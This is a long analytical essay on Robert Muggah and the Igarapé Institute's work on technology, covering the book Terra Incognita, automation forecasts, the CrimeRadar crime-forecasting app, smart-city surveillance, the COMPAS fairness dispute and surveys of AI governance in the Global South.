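# Robert Muggah and the Igarapé Institute on artificial intelligence and emerging technology

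## Muggah, the Igarapé Institute and Terra Incognita, to 2020

Robert Muggah is a Canadian political scientist who writes about cities, security and new technology. He earned a doctorate at Oxford in 2008, and much of his earlier work dealt with the arms trade, homicide and urban violence. With Ilona Szabó de Carvalho he founded the Igarapé Institute, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro that works on security and development. His own biography dates the founding to 2010, but other accounts date it to 2011. The institute publishes research, presses governments to change policy and builds digital tools, including software that forecasts crime. Muggah is also a co-founder and principal of the SecDev Group, a cybersecurity and digital risk firm.

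The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly Davos meeting of political and business leaders, has published many of his essays on technology. His Forum biography lists three terms on its council on the future of cities, work on councils for humanitarian action and conflict prevention, and advising since 2018 on the *Global Risks Report*, the Forum's annual ranking of threats. It also lists TED talks on fragile and resilient cities in 2015, 2017 and 2019.

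The same biography discloses advisory work for Bytedance (the owner of TikTok), Google and Meta, as well as for McKinsey, UN agencies and the World Bank. In 2014 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, also picked the institute for one of ten grants. The ties to Bytedance, Google and Meta matter because these companies build AI systems and Muggah later wrote about the rules for such systems. The biography doesn't give the subjects of the advisory work or the fees, so it is unclear how close the work came to AI policy.

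Three terms recur throughout Muggah's writing and the institute's. Predictive analytics is software that uses patterns in past data to estimate how likely future events are. AI governance means the laws, standards, policies and institutions that steer how AI is built and used. The institute uses "the Global South" to mean the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

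### The book and its maps

Muggah's longest treatment of technology before the AI boom is *Terra Incognita: 100 Maps to Survive the Next 100 Years* (2020), which he wrote with Ian Goldin, professor of globalisation and development at Oxford. The illustrated hardback of about 500 pages came out in London that August. Its subjects include pandemics, climate, cities, war, migration, inequality, health and education, with accelerating technology, including AI, as one theme among them.

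The maps came from the CREATE Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its EarthTime system grew out of projects for exploring very large panoramic images. The engineers later added datasets from the United Nations, NASA, the US Geological Survey and others, so viewers can watch refugee movements or forest fires unfold across a picture of the planet. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *New UK Book Provides Perspectives For Navigating Uncertain Times* (2020), the team made dozens of new maps for the book, some from data only a few months old. Illah Nourbakhsh, the lab's director, found it ironic that one of its most advanced systems was supplying pictures for a traditional hardcover. EarthTime's strength is showing movement over time, but a printed page can only show a few frames, which may be why the publisher also planned to release the visualisations as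 short online videos.

Goldin contributed the theory, and Muggah was a natural partner for the project because he collects maps and had already produced visualisations of homicide and the arms trade.

### Connection, speed and slow institutions

The reasoning behind the book is easiest to follow in two essays by Muggah and Goldin. The Forum published the first, *How to survive and thrive in our age of uncertainty*, in 2019, with a note that the book would appear later that year. The book instead came out during the coronavirus pandemic. By then they had written the second, *The World After Coronavirus Cannot Be the Same* (March 2020), which treats the virus as a demonstration of their case.

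They start with the gains from globalisation. Trade, finance and travel across borders grew quickly from the 1980s to the 2000s, and in the 2020 essay they credit that growth with the fastest fall in poverty in history, with more than two billion people leaving extreme poverty since the late 1990s. That number looks high. By the World Bank's usual measure, the number of extremely poor people fell by a little over one billion between 1990 and 2015. No one disputes that poverty fell, though, and this explains why neither author wants to undo globalisation.

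The links that carry goods and money also spread crises. In 2008 the failure of American banks and mortgage lenders turned into a worldwide slump, with losses that the 2019 essay puts at roughly $10 trillion. By late March 2020 a virus first seen in December had reached 176 countries. Both problems started locally and spread worldwide because little separated one part of the system from the next.

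New technology then cuts the time available to respond. In the 2019 essay, the authors list artificial intelligence, robotics, genomics and biotechnology, and argue that the pace of change makes it "virtually impossible to plan ahead". They think political parties can run a government from day to day but struggle to plan realistically for the next five or ten years. Schools also struggle to plan, since nobody knows which skills will be useful when today's pupils start work.

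Institutions change slowly, and most operate only within national borders. The 2020 essay gives the example of the World Health Organization, whose member states have kept it short of money and authority. In the essay's account, one failure also makes the next more likely. The 2008 crisis discredited experts and brought populists to power. The populists turned away from international bodies, which were then weaker when the next shock arrived.

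Nearly all of this predates Goldin's partnership with Muggah. Goldin and Mariathasan (2014) set out the theory in *The Butterfly Defect*, six years before the maps. The title plays on the butterfly effect, the idea from complexity theory that a tiny disturbance can have huge consequences far away. The book is about systemic risk, which Goldin describes in an article also called *The Butterfly Defect* as a vulnerability that lets a single node disrupt a whole network. One of the book's cases is the North American blackout of August 2003. A software bug silenced an alarm in Ohio, operators missed the overloaded lines, and the failure spread as far as New York, at a cost of $6 billion to $10 billion.

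Goldin and Mariathasan trace pandemics, cyberattacks, financial crises and broken supply chains to four shared causes. Economies have become more open and dependent on one another. Systems have grown so complex that people can no longer tell cause from effect. Technology advances in leaps, while institutions change gradually. National governments act separately to try to manage regional or global processes. *Terra Incognita* applies this framework to a wider set of topics and adds pictures.

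The essays' account of contagion is strong, and the pandemic bore it out within months. Their account of why institutions fail is less settled, because they offer two explanations without separating them. One is that technology moves faster than lawmaking. The other is that governments chose to weaken institutions. The 2020 essay blames the Reagan and Thatcher governments for stripping the state of its capacity to redistribute income, and powerful countries for sidelining the United Nations. A quicker bureaucracy would not have reversed those decisions. The distinction matters for AI because expert bodies that can update rules quickly are the remedy if the problem is speed, but governments that have the power to act and prefer not to will ignore such bodies, however quick they are.

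The early successes the essay cites are evidence for capable states at least as much as for global institutions. It presents Singapore, South Korea, Hong Kong, Hangzhou and Taiwan as models for handling the virus. In each case a national or city government acted competently at home, and Taiwan is not a member of the World Health Organization. International cooperation may still have been the better way to get vaccines to poor countries, which the authors also wanted.

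In a 2026 essay for the World Economic Forum, Muggah still wants governments and firms to strengthen interdependence and update institutions, and he calls fatalism "tempting but misplaced". But he now also describes states using economic and digital links as weapons against one another. Unlike an accident such as the Ohio alarm bug, which everyone would like to prevent, cutting off a rival's supplies is deliberate, and better monitoring of the network does not dissuade a government from doing it.

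### Automation, jobs and the gap between countries

The 2019 essay reports "widespread fears" that automation will cause mass unemployment in rich and poor countries and that algorithms could manipulate voters, but it endorses neither prediction. The 2020 essay goes further and asserts a mechanism.

For decades a poor country's main advantage in world trade was cheap labour. Clothing and electronics companies moved production to where wages were low, their factories hired workers with little schooling, and incomes rose. Goldin and Muggah argue that robotics, AI and 3D printing remove that advantage. Once machines do most of the work, wages matter less, and a company may prefer to manufacture close to its customers, who want quick delivery and customised goods. Politicians who want to bring production home also encourage this. Goldin and Muggah expected the pandemic to speed up the shift,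 and guessed that supply chains had been at their most scattered in 2019.

They extended the point to services, writing that computers in a headquarters basement could now do call centre and administrative work more cheaply than people in distant countries. They wrote this more than two and a half years before ChatGPT, and it is the most far-sighted passage in either essay, since countries without factories had hoped to win these jobs. They added that 100 million people were expected to enter Africa's labour market over the following decade.

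Neither essay estimates how many jobs are at risk. The best-known estimates of the period came from elsewhere. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working at the Oxford Martin School while Goldin was its director, asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and on the skills each occupation requires, then used it to score about 700 occupations. They estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk. In 2016 the World Bank applied the method to poorer countries and put the share at about two thirds of all jobs.

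That last figure was widely repeated without its qualifications. The World Economic Forum's *In the developing world, two-thirds of jobs could be lost to robots* (2016) took it from a UN report that had cited the Bank. The Bank had estimated the share of jobs that machines could in principle do, not the share that employers would automate. A robot has to be very cheap to replace someone who earns a few dollars a day, so employers in the countries with the most automatable jobs have the least reason to automate them.

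Other researchers got very different answers for the same economies. New York University's Center on International Cooperation (2020) compared several estimates. Melanie Arntz and colleagues put the share of jobs at risk at 9 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in Britain, while the accounting firm PwC put it at 38 and 30 per cent. Much of the gap between Arntz's estimate and Frey's arises because Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks individual workers do. They found that most people in a "risky" occupation spend part of their day on something hard to automate. A forecast that moves from 9 to 47 per cent depending on that choice is a poor basis for policy. The Center considered the exact shares uncertain but the concern for developing countries valid, because more of their people do routine work and because manufacturing had been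 the usual route to economic development.

These forecasts had no firm date, so they cannot strictly be proved wrong, but they misjudged which jobs would come under pressure. Frey and Osborne rated software developers and writers among the safest occupations, and by 2026 AI systems were producing code and prose in quantity. Adoption has been slower than the headlines implied. *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cited Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Labour's share of income has fallen, as the pessimists feared. *International Business Times*'s *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) put employee pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, with 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI is only one possible cause. Both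 figures cover only the United States, so they reveal little about the prospects of young workers in Africa and South Asia, the group Goldin and Muggah were most worried about.

Their argument is strongest on inequality between countries, where it does not depend on any job forecast. In March 2020 the United States agreed a $2 trillion aid package, and Britain was covering 80 per cent of wages up to a monthly cap. Poor countries could do nothing similar, so the same shock did more lasting damage there. Poorer people were also hit harder within countries. Those who shared a single room and lived on daily earnings could not isolate, and in the United States 44 million people had no health coverage. Automation would expose the same weaknesses if it came quickly, because a state that cannot pay wages through a lockdown cannot retrain displaced workers either.

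### What the authors proposed

Reviewing *The Butterfly Defect* for the London School of Economics, Verkhivker (2015) admired Goldin and Mariathasan's diagnosis but found their recommendations too general. They called for transparency, inclusiveness and resilience, and Verkhivker wanted concrete examples of how to fix a particular network. This criticism applies less to Goldin and Muggah's later proposals on the pandemic, which were specific: a basic income for everyone in need, a "global Marshall plan" to keep poor governments solvent, free distribution of vaccines, and a coalition of willing states to lead if the G20 would not. Their advice on technology remained general. The 2019 essay asks for "greater literacy with complex ideas" and a longer view. Neither essay proposes a regulator, a treaty or a principle for AI.

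The two men also differ in temper, as far as one can distinguish their views. In an interview with StratNews Global, *Mapping the past and the present to anticipate a better future*, Goldin warned of "a very dangerous and less prosperous world" unless people learn their lessons. Muggah wanted readers to be motivated to act, because "the future is what we make it". His solo writing from the period is similar. In *‘Good enough’ global cooperation is key to our survival*, he lists the standard fears, including that AI will eliminate most jobs and perhaps humanity, and then tells readers that giving up in despair would be precisely the wrong response.

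### Medhora on what maps hide

Rohinton Medhora, a development specialist at McGill University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, reviewed the book in 2022. In *Take Out Your Map and Look*, Medhora writes that maps are concise but carry the prejudices of the people who draw them and "unwittingly lay bare what we don't know". Medhora adds that a map-maker's choice of centre reveals a lot about how they think. The review's example is a Babylonian clay tablet, about 2,600 years old, that puts Babylon and the Euphrates in the middle, shows neighbouring settlements as circles, and depicts whatever lay beyond them as myth.

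*Terra Incognita* partly answers this. Satellites photograph the Sahel as readily as Switzerland, so the base image doesn't put any region at the center, and the title is an admission that some ground is unknown. The problem is the data laid on top. EarthTime can display only what someone has counted, and UN bodies and American government agencies do most of the counting. Fires, melting ice and registered refugees show up well, but informal work, which employs most people in many poor countries, shows up badly.

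This weakens the book's claims about AI most. Satellites can detect a burning forest but not the loss of a clerk's job to a computer program. Maps of industrial robots or internet access can show where machines and connections are, but the argument about lost advantage needs evidence that a factory in Ohio opened at the expense of one in Dhaka. Readers must look for that evidence in trade and employment records or accept the claim on trust.

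## Crime forecasting, smart cities and surveillance, to 2023

The Igarapé Institute has built crime-forecasting software and warned governments about such software. Its tool CrimeRadar, a free online map launched in August 2016 during the Rio Olympics, estimated the risk of crime across metropolitan Rio de Janeiro. The institute had the idea and gathered the data, the data analytics firm Via Science wrote the forecasting algorithms, and Mosaico, a local software company, designed the app.

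### CrimeRadar

The forecasts drew on official records of about 14 million incidents from 42 police precincts between January 2010 and March 2016, according to a CityLab report quoted in Legally Sociable's *The first publicly available “pre-crime” map* (2016). The researchers also used calls to Rio's emergency number.

In *What happens when we can predict crimes before they happen?*, Muggah (2017) traced the mathematics of crime forecasting to the study of earthquakes. A fault line makes some places prone to earthquakes, and each earthquake can set off aftershocks nearby. Crime forecasters similarly assume that a nightclub or street corner may attract trouble for years, and that one robbery raises the chance of another nearby soon afterwards. For each patch of the map, such a model adds a background rate learned from the long record to a temporary increase from each recent crime, which shrinks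 with distance and time. Via Science's software was proprietary, so outsiders can't check how CrimeRadar balanced the two.

Anyone with a phone or a browser could use CrimeRadar. Its "future" view coloured the map from green to red for different hours and days of the coming week. Its "past" view showed a year of homicides, police killings, violent assaults and fatal robberies. About 80 per cent of lethal violence happened on less than 2 per cent of the city's blocks. Police forces usually keep such forecasts to themselves, and Muggah called CrimeRadar the world's first for the public. He hoped residents would use it to plan their journeys and press politicians for better protection. He also thought it would calm people, since 81 per cent of locals believed they were at risk of murder even though the murder rate had halved in a decade.

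As a precaution, the developers removed personal details and showed risk only for fairly large blocks ("250 square meter blocks", presumably meaning squares 250 metres across). They also deleted unreliable data, including data from "chronically under-serviced areas". This protects poor districts from forecasts based on bad records, but leaves their residents with less information than anyone else. Muggah does not explain how the map coloured areas with missing data.

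Some activists in Rio objected to the whole idea. Duarte (2021), in *The Making of Crime Predictions*, an independent study of how the app was developed, cites two Facebook posts from the month of the launch. Activists wrote in the title of one that the app would widen criminalisation, and complained in the other that the criminalisation of favelas, Rio's poor informal settlements, was coming from all sides. Duarte argues that every step between a police report and a risk score changes what people see as dangerous, so the map is never a neutral display of crime.

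Muggah described CrimeRadar as open-source and contrasted it with the "black box" products that companies sell to police. This was only partly true, because the public could see CrimeRadar's forecasts but not the method behind them. *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities* (Aguirre, Badran and Muggah, 2019), a case study for a UN smart-cities programme, states that the forecasting engine ran on Via Science's proprietary architecture.

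### Did it work?

The evidence for CrimeRadar's benefits is very thin. In 2017 Muggah cited a survey of "dozens of users" who said it had helped them decide how to get around. The UN case study, dated October 2019, credits the app with greater safety, more economic activity, more efficient policing and lower carbon emissions from reduced patrols, but gives no figures. Several of these claimed benefits concern police patrols, although the Rio app was for residents and tourists. Three months earlier, the same three staff members had admitted in a footnote that nobody was updating the algorithm or the data any more and that the website warned visitors about this.

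That footnote appears in Aguirre, Badran and Muggah (2019), in *Future Crime*, a much more careful paper. It calls the evidence on crime prediction mixed and says that only controlled evaluations can settle the matter. Its table of results from other cities bears this out:

- In Shreveport, Louisiana, a randomised trial found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.
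- In Los Angeles, a randomised trial found an average fall of 7.4 per cent, but the founders of PredPol, the company selling the software, ran it themselves.
- In La Plata, Argentina, crime in the identified hot spots reportedly fell by 40 per cent, with no evaluation at all.

In Kent, England, 8.5 per cent of crimes happened inside the boxes drawn by PredPol, compared with 5 per cent inside those drawn by police analysts. PredPol still missed more than nine in ten crimes. The institute titled its web summary of the paper *Artificial intelligence can improve policing*, which is more than these results support.

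From 2018 the institute worked with the military police of Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil, on a version for planning patrols. It announced a randomised trial for 2020 that would measure crime, displacement of crime to other areas, response times and public trust. This was the right test, but the institute does not appear to have published a result. It nevertheless writes, on an undated page for police forces, that mapping and prediction systems can cut crime by as much as 40 per cent. The McKinsey estimate in *Future Crime* was 10 to 11 per cent.

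### How forecasts can feed themselves

Police records include only the crimes that people reported or officers noticed. A forecasting system that relies on these records can create a feedback loop, in which it directs police to places with more recorded crime and they then record more crime there.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled the first more heavily, so the records show 60 incidents there and 40 in the second. The software ranks the first district as riskier, and the only spare patrol car goes there. Its officers record ten more offences while nobody is looking in the second district, so the totals become 70 and 40. After another round they are 80 and 40, and the first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60 to 67 per cent, though the true rates never differed. Each forecast appears accurate because the police find crime where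 the software sends them.

Research cited in *Future Crime* found that this feedback loop is strongest when the data consist of crimes officers discovered on patrol. Reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise police to label every incident by who reported it. Police also need residents in every district to trust the emergency line, because a neighbourhood that never calls will look safer than it is.

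Data from the United States are consistent with the loop. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed PredPol forecasts that had been left unsecured online. The software disproportionately sent patrols to Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods, some of which received several predictions a day, while many whiter and richer areas went years without one. Real differences in crime could explain some of this pattern, so it doesn't prove that a loop was at work, but it does undercut the promise that software would remove bias.

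CrimeRadar's Rio version was less exposed to feedback loops than PredPol because it included emergency calls and its main users did not command patrol cars. The Santa Catarina version restored the loop between forecasts and patrols. The institute says it tested that algorithm for fairness to avoid feedback loops, but does not give the method or the outcome. It makes the police department responsible for fairness, accuracy, explanations and redress, and keeps only auditability for itself. This is an odd division of labour, because *Future Crime* warns that finding bias in a dataset takes deep knowledge of statistics, mathematics and programming, which the institute and its partners were more likely to have than a state police force.

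### Smart cities as surveilled cities

A smart city uses networked sensors, cameras, apps and the data they collect to run its services. In April 2021 *Foreign Policy* published *‘Smart’ Cities Are Surveilled Cities* by Muggah and Greg Walton, a fellow at SecDev and a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. The Business Standard later reprinted it in full.

Muggah and Walton begin by writing that cities in at least 56 countries use AI-powered surveillance. Their main example is Shanghai, where Alibaba's City Brain system oversees more than 1,100 facial recognition cameras. Satellites, drones and fixed cameras there capture over 20 million images a day, and the authorities can track bus, metro and credit cards in real time. Chinese firms export similar equipment to Latin America, Africa and other parts of Asia. The essay attributes the industry to "Chinese and US-based companies", but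 four of the five it names are Chinese and the fifth, Axis, is Swedish.

In 2019, San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition, and 13 other US cities followed within two years, partly because the systems made more mistakes with people of colour. But the bans were hard to enforce, and campaigners still found more than 2,700 cameras in use in San Francisco for police surveillance, property security and traffic monitoring.

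In the second half of the essay, Muggah and Walton argue that billions of badly secured devices are a greater danger than facial recognition. Every networked traffic light or water pump gives an attacker another way in. Hundreds of cities had already reported disruption to websites, emergency call centres, health systems or utilities. Residents who stop trusting these systems may avoid online health care and banking, which defeats the purpose of a smart city. Muggah and Walton thought there could be more than 75 billion connected devices by 2025. The research firm IoT Analytics later put the number at around 21 billion, but their argument doesn't depend on the forecast.

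Their remedies follow from the second half. They want governments to require passwords, authentication and encryption on every connected device sold. They want cities to teach residents basic digital safety, scan constantly for vulnerable wireless devices and automate their response to attacks. These are sensible measures against hackers, but they do almost nothing about surveillance by the city itself, since encrypting a camera does not stop the city from using it to watch people. On that problem, the essay says only that new technology must not reinforce "disproportionate surveillance", without explaining how to judge what is disproportionate. Constant scanning of wireless networks is also a form of monitoring, which the two men recognise when they ask cities to explain it properly to citizens. Digital risk is SecDev's business, which may help explain why both men saw the problem mainly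 as one of security.

### The 2023 essay and China's scores

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Muggah wrote an essay on predictive AI for Project Syndicate with Gabriella Seiler and Gordon LaForge. They announced a task force on predictive analytics in the Global South. They argued that predictive tools will strengthen surveillance by authoritarian states, that biased data and flawed design lead to discrimination, and that the gains from using these tools at work go to managers and shareholders at workers' expense. Citing the precautionary principle, they advised against using powerful algorithms whose effects are "disputed or unknown".

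The three authors illustrate the first claim with China's social credit system, which they say uses financial, criminal and online data to assign a score to every person in the country. This is wrong. Scholars who studied the regulations, such as Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies and Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, found no national score. They describe a patchwork of databases and blacklists that ministries, courts and local governments run separately, much of it aimed at companies. A few cities experimented with points for residents, and an Alibaba affiliate ran a voluntary commercial score called Sesame Credit. Foreign reports often merged all of these into one system.

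Some of the penalties in the essay are real. Chinese courts keep a public list of people who fail to pay what a judgment requires, and anyone on it can be barred from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets or sending a child to an expensive private school. But the courts list people for something a court says they have already done. This involves no algorithmic prediction, so even an accurate account of the list would be weak evidence about predictive tools.

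By then, China's Health Code was a better example. During the pandemic, it gave people a green, yellow or red status that decided whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

### False alarms and missed threats

The Henan case comes from *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), a *Journal of Democracy* article that challenges the idea of AI as a perfect instrument of repression. Any system that rates people by risk needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If a government sets the threshold low, it catches more opponents but also harasses more innocent people, who may turn against it. Raising the threshold spares innocent people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better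 technology can shift this trade-off but not eliminate it.

Active dissidents are rare, so even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that judges 99 per cent of people correctly will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is right. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that, as a result, China has swung between tight control and sudden relaxation, as when it abandoned most of its "zero covid" rules in December 2022 after nationwide protests.

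The arithmetic is correct, but it is less conclusive than they suggest. Narrowing a million people down to 10,000 is useful to a police force. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy checked only those 10,000, it would wrongly flag about 100 innocent people and still catch nearly all of the real threats. In practice the two tests would probably share some errors, since both would be trained on the same censored and evasive behaviour. The dilemma also depends on false alarms doing the ruler some harm, and a government that doesn't mind detaining innocent people can set the threshold very low. In Henan there was no statistical error to correct, because officials already knew whom they wanted to stop and the software let them do it easily.

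Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people whom the state already suspects, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human officers. Most of Muggah and Walton's 2021 examples, such as facial recognition and travel card records, involve uses of this kind, and the fear behind them is well founded. The evidence is weaker for the 2023 claim, which is about prediction. A state can use AI to track known critics much more reliably than to identify people who will become critics.

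### The dispute over the recidivism tool

Muggah, Seiler and LaForge cite an AI system for US judges as an example of biased data causing discrimination, writing that it "erroneously determined" that Black defendants were far more likely than white ones to reoffend. The system, COMPAS, gives defendants a risk score. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests in the two years after scoring. Among those with no new arrest, 45 per cent of Black defendants had been rated medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both races, because about six in ten of the people flagged in each group went on to reoffend.

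Both sides' numbers were right, and a hypothetical example shows how. A tool is used on two groups of 100 people and is equally good for both by two measures: it flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 30 |
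| People flagged who don't reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 12 ÷ 70 = 17% |

A harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as a harmless person outside the group, although the tool did not use group membership. This happens because Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more of its members, and the resulting mistakes are spread over a smaller number of harmless people.

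Adjusting the tool would replace one disparity with another. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 17 per cent while still catching 30 reoffenders, the tool could wrongly flag only about nine people in that group. More than three quarters of its flags in Group A would then be correct, against 60 per cent in Group B, so a flag would indicate a higher chance of reoffending in Group A. In 2016 and 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no imperfect tool can be fair by all of these measures at once when groups reoffend at different rates.

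The word "erroneously" is therefore misleading. Black defendants in Broward County had a higher rate of new arrests, 51 per cent against 39, so their higher average scores were not a mistake. The dispute is over which kind of equality a court should want. *Future Crime* made the same omission four years earlier, reporting in a single sentence that COMPAS "was found to be biased against minorities" without mentioning the reply.

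The essay's broader point about biased data still holds, but for a reason not given in the essay. An arrest is only a rough sign of an offence. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffend than of the white defendants who do, and part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing. ProPublica and Northpointe both treated arrests as the true measure of reoffending, so neither could measure this effect.

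The claim about workers is less well supported. The three authors say that predictive algorithms have so far raised profits at the expense of rank-and-file staff, especially in the gig economy, but they cite no study or figure. The claim is plausible where an app sets a driver's pay by rules the driver can't see.

### Would precaution have stopped CrimeRadar?

The rule in the 2023 essay would probably have applied to CrimeRadar. If it was the first public crime forecast in the world, nobody could have known its effects in August 2016, and the activists' posts show that those effects were soon disputed. Six months after the launch, Muggah wrote that police forecasting had produced "mixed results" and raised hard ethical questions. Unlike in the later essay, however, he argued that predictive analytics were "here to stay", so cities should invest in open tools and set up independent audits.

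CrimeRadar's defenders could reasonably say that the rule applies to "powerful" algorithms, and that the Rio app, a voluntary map with no control over patrols, loans or prison sentences, was not one. The map could still have driven customers away from the districts it coloured red. This defence doesn't work for the Santa Catarina version, which was meant to direct police officers.

The institute does not seem to have publicly applied the principle to its own tool. It came closest in a manual produced with the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank. In *Implementing Responsible and Ethical Use of Crime Prediction Technologies*, Stone (2022) supports using such tools once "a high degree of caution has been exercised". Stone says a police force should first audit its data, check that its staff and systems are ready, and assess who might benefit and who might suffer, then drop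 the plan if the risks are too high. Afterwards, independent experts should compare the forecasts with other sources, such as hospital admissions. Stone presents CrimeRadar as a good example because it served ordinary people as well as the police, but doesn't mention that its forecasts had gone out of date.

The essay's rule would stop a tool if its effects are disputed, while Stone's looser standard treats the dispute as a reason to investigate first. Stone's standard is easier to defend, because a strict ban on tools with unknown effects would also forbid the trials that could reveal them. CrimeRadar would have struggled to meet even Stone's standard in 2016. Its developers cleaned the data and limited the detail on the map, but the institute's published accounts mention no independent audit before the launch.

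The effects of the Santa Catarina trial, which could have strengthened the evidence for the police version, remain unknown because no result has been published. Even so, on its page for police, the institute offers the software on request to other departments that meet its transparency and reporting standards.

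## Who writes the rules for AI: the Global South studies, 2023 to 2025

With the task force from the March 2023 essay, the Igarapé Institute shifted its focus from whether a police force should use a particular tool to which countries get to write the rules for AI. Over the next two years, Muggah and his co-authors produced two surveys of AI policies, a guide for governments and a set of requests to the G20. They called the gap between rich and developing countries in their power to shape those rules the "AI governance divide".

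### The task force

The Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Development was a joint project of the institute and New America, a Washington think tank. The Global Innovation Fund, a London-based investor in development projects, paid for part of it. In *Technical Notes*, the organisers Muggah, Seiler and LaForge (2024) complained that the debate on ethical AI was happening overwhelmingly in North America and Western Europe. They wanted to agree on first principles for using predictive tools in public safety and sustainable development in poorer countries.

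Muggah's biography dates the task force to 2022, but the March 2023 essay, which Addis Fortune (2023) reprinted, calls it "recently launched". Both can be right if the institute recruited the members in 2022, because they held the first of their three discussions in March 2023 and the others in June and October.

The Igarapé Institute's page on the task force lists 15 members and their posts, including one observer. Among them are Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who runs the news site Rappler, and Rumman Chowdhury, who used to direct machine-learning ethics at Twitter. Eight of the 15 hold posts at organisations based in North America or Europe, and five at organisations in Brazil, India, the Philippines and South Africa. That is an awkward balance for a group meant to correct the dominance of rich countries, although some members at Western institutions, such as the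 Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun at Yale, come from the Global South.

The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The published notes are largely the organisers' background papers, so it is hard to tell what the members contributed. A footnote cites ChatGPT as the source for a list of example uses. The organisers left out privacy and data collection for lack of time, a large omission for a project that covers facial recognition.

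The most useful idea in the notes is the distinction between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it does what its operator wants, and socially aligned if its effects on everyone else are acceptable too. Software that plans police patrols could satisfy the police chief but harm residents of one district. Muggah and colleagues recommend independent fairness tests, outside audits and social impact assessments to catch such cases.

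### The first count

In January 2024 the Igarapé Institute published the first survey, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South*, by Giulia Neaher, a researcher on the project, with help from Muggah and three others. Neaher counted AI policy instruments, meaning any law, strategy, standard or set of principles on AI, whether binding or voluntary. Most entries came from existing lists, chiefly those of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The rest came from web searches and news reports.

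The total was 473 instruments from 2011 to 2023. Europe issued 207 of them, or 44 per cent. Asia issued 92 and North America 91, about 19 per cent each. Latin America issued 26, Oceania 18 and Africa 11, and international bodies issued the other 28. Only ten were binding agreements. Companies and industry groups issued 63, more than civil society did.

Neaher argued that countries which move first set the rules for everyone else and overlook problems found mainly in poorer countries. The bulletin's example is data labelling, the low-paid work of tagging the text and images used to train AI models. Kenyan labellers had complained of harassment, union-busting and exposure to graphic material, but the supposedly global AI policies written in rich countries did not regulate their work.

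The survey also showed new instruments falling every year from a peak of 121 in 2019 to 15 in 2023, a trend that turned out to be wrong. Neaher suggested that most countries able to regulate AI might already have done so, or that the dataset might be missing some policies. A figure in the same bulletin pointed to missing policies. Stanford University had counted 37 AI-related laws passed in 2022, while the institute had found just 24 instruments of any kind for that year.

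Neaher advised developing countries to:

- invest in AI research, digital infrastructure and training, and try to keep skilled people from emigrating;
- strengthen the legislatures and civil society groups that would have to pass and defend any rules;
- press their interests in international forums;
- draft policies jointly with their neighbours;
- pass regulations of their own.

Most of this requires money and trained staff, and Neaher had already cited the shortage of both as a reason these countries were behind.

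### Advice for governments

The guide for policymakers, *Responsible and Safe AI* by Neaher, LaForge, Muggah and Seiler (2024), followed in April. It defines responsible AI as AI that serves the public benefit and has built-in safeguards against harm to society. Despite its title, the guide does not define safe AI separately and treats safety as one part of responsibility.

The guide recommends that officials make policy in the three stages engineers use to build an AI system: design, development and deployment. At the design stage, a government decides which problem to solve, whether it needs a binding law or a recommendation, and whether to cover one sector or all of them. It then puts someone in charge, appoints a group of experts to draft a proposal, and consults others, including companies, before acting. After the policy takes effect, officials keep monitoring and revising it. The guide's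 example is Brazil, where a legal commission began work in 2022 and its bill reached the Senate in 2023. After almost a year of debate, a senator introduced a looser version that gave less weight to individual rights.

This is sensible advice for a ministry starting from nothing, but it gives little help with hard choices. Neaher and colleagues write that algorithms should be fair, meaning that they "treat all users equally". The COMPAS dispute showed that measures of equal treatment can conflict, so an official who follows this advice still has to choose between them. The authors prefer broad principles to technical rules because principles stay relevant as the technology changes, but it is also easier for a company to claim it has met a principle than a technical rule.

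### The requests to the G20

In August 2024 Muggah, Seiler and LaForge made the same argument in a policy brief for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. Brazil was chairing the G20, a forum of large economies, that year. In New America's announcement of the brief, *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* (2024), Muggah warned that without more power for developing countries, AI would "solely reflect the national and commercial interests of wealthy nations".

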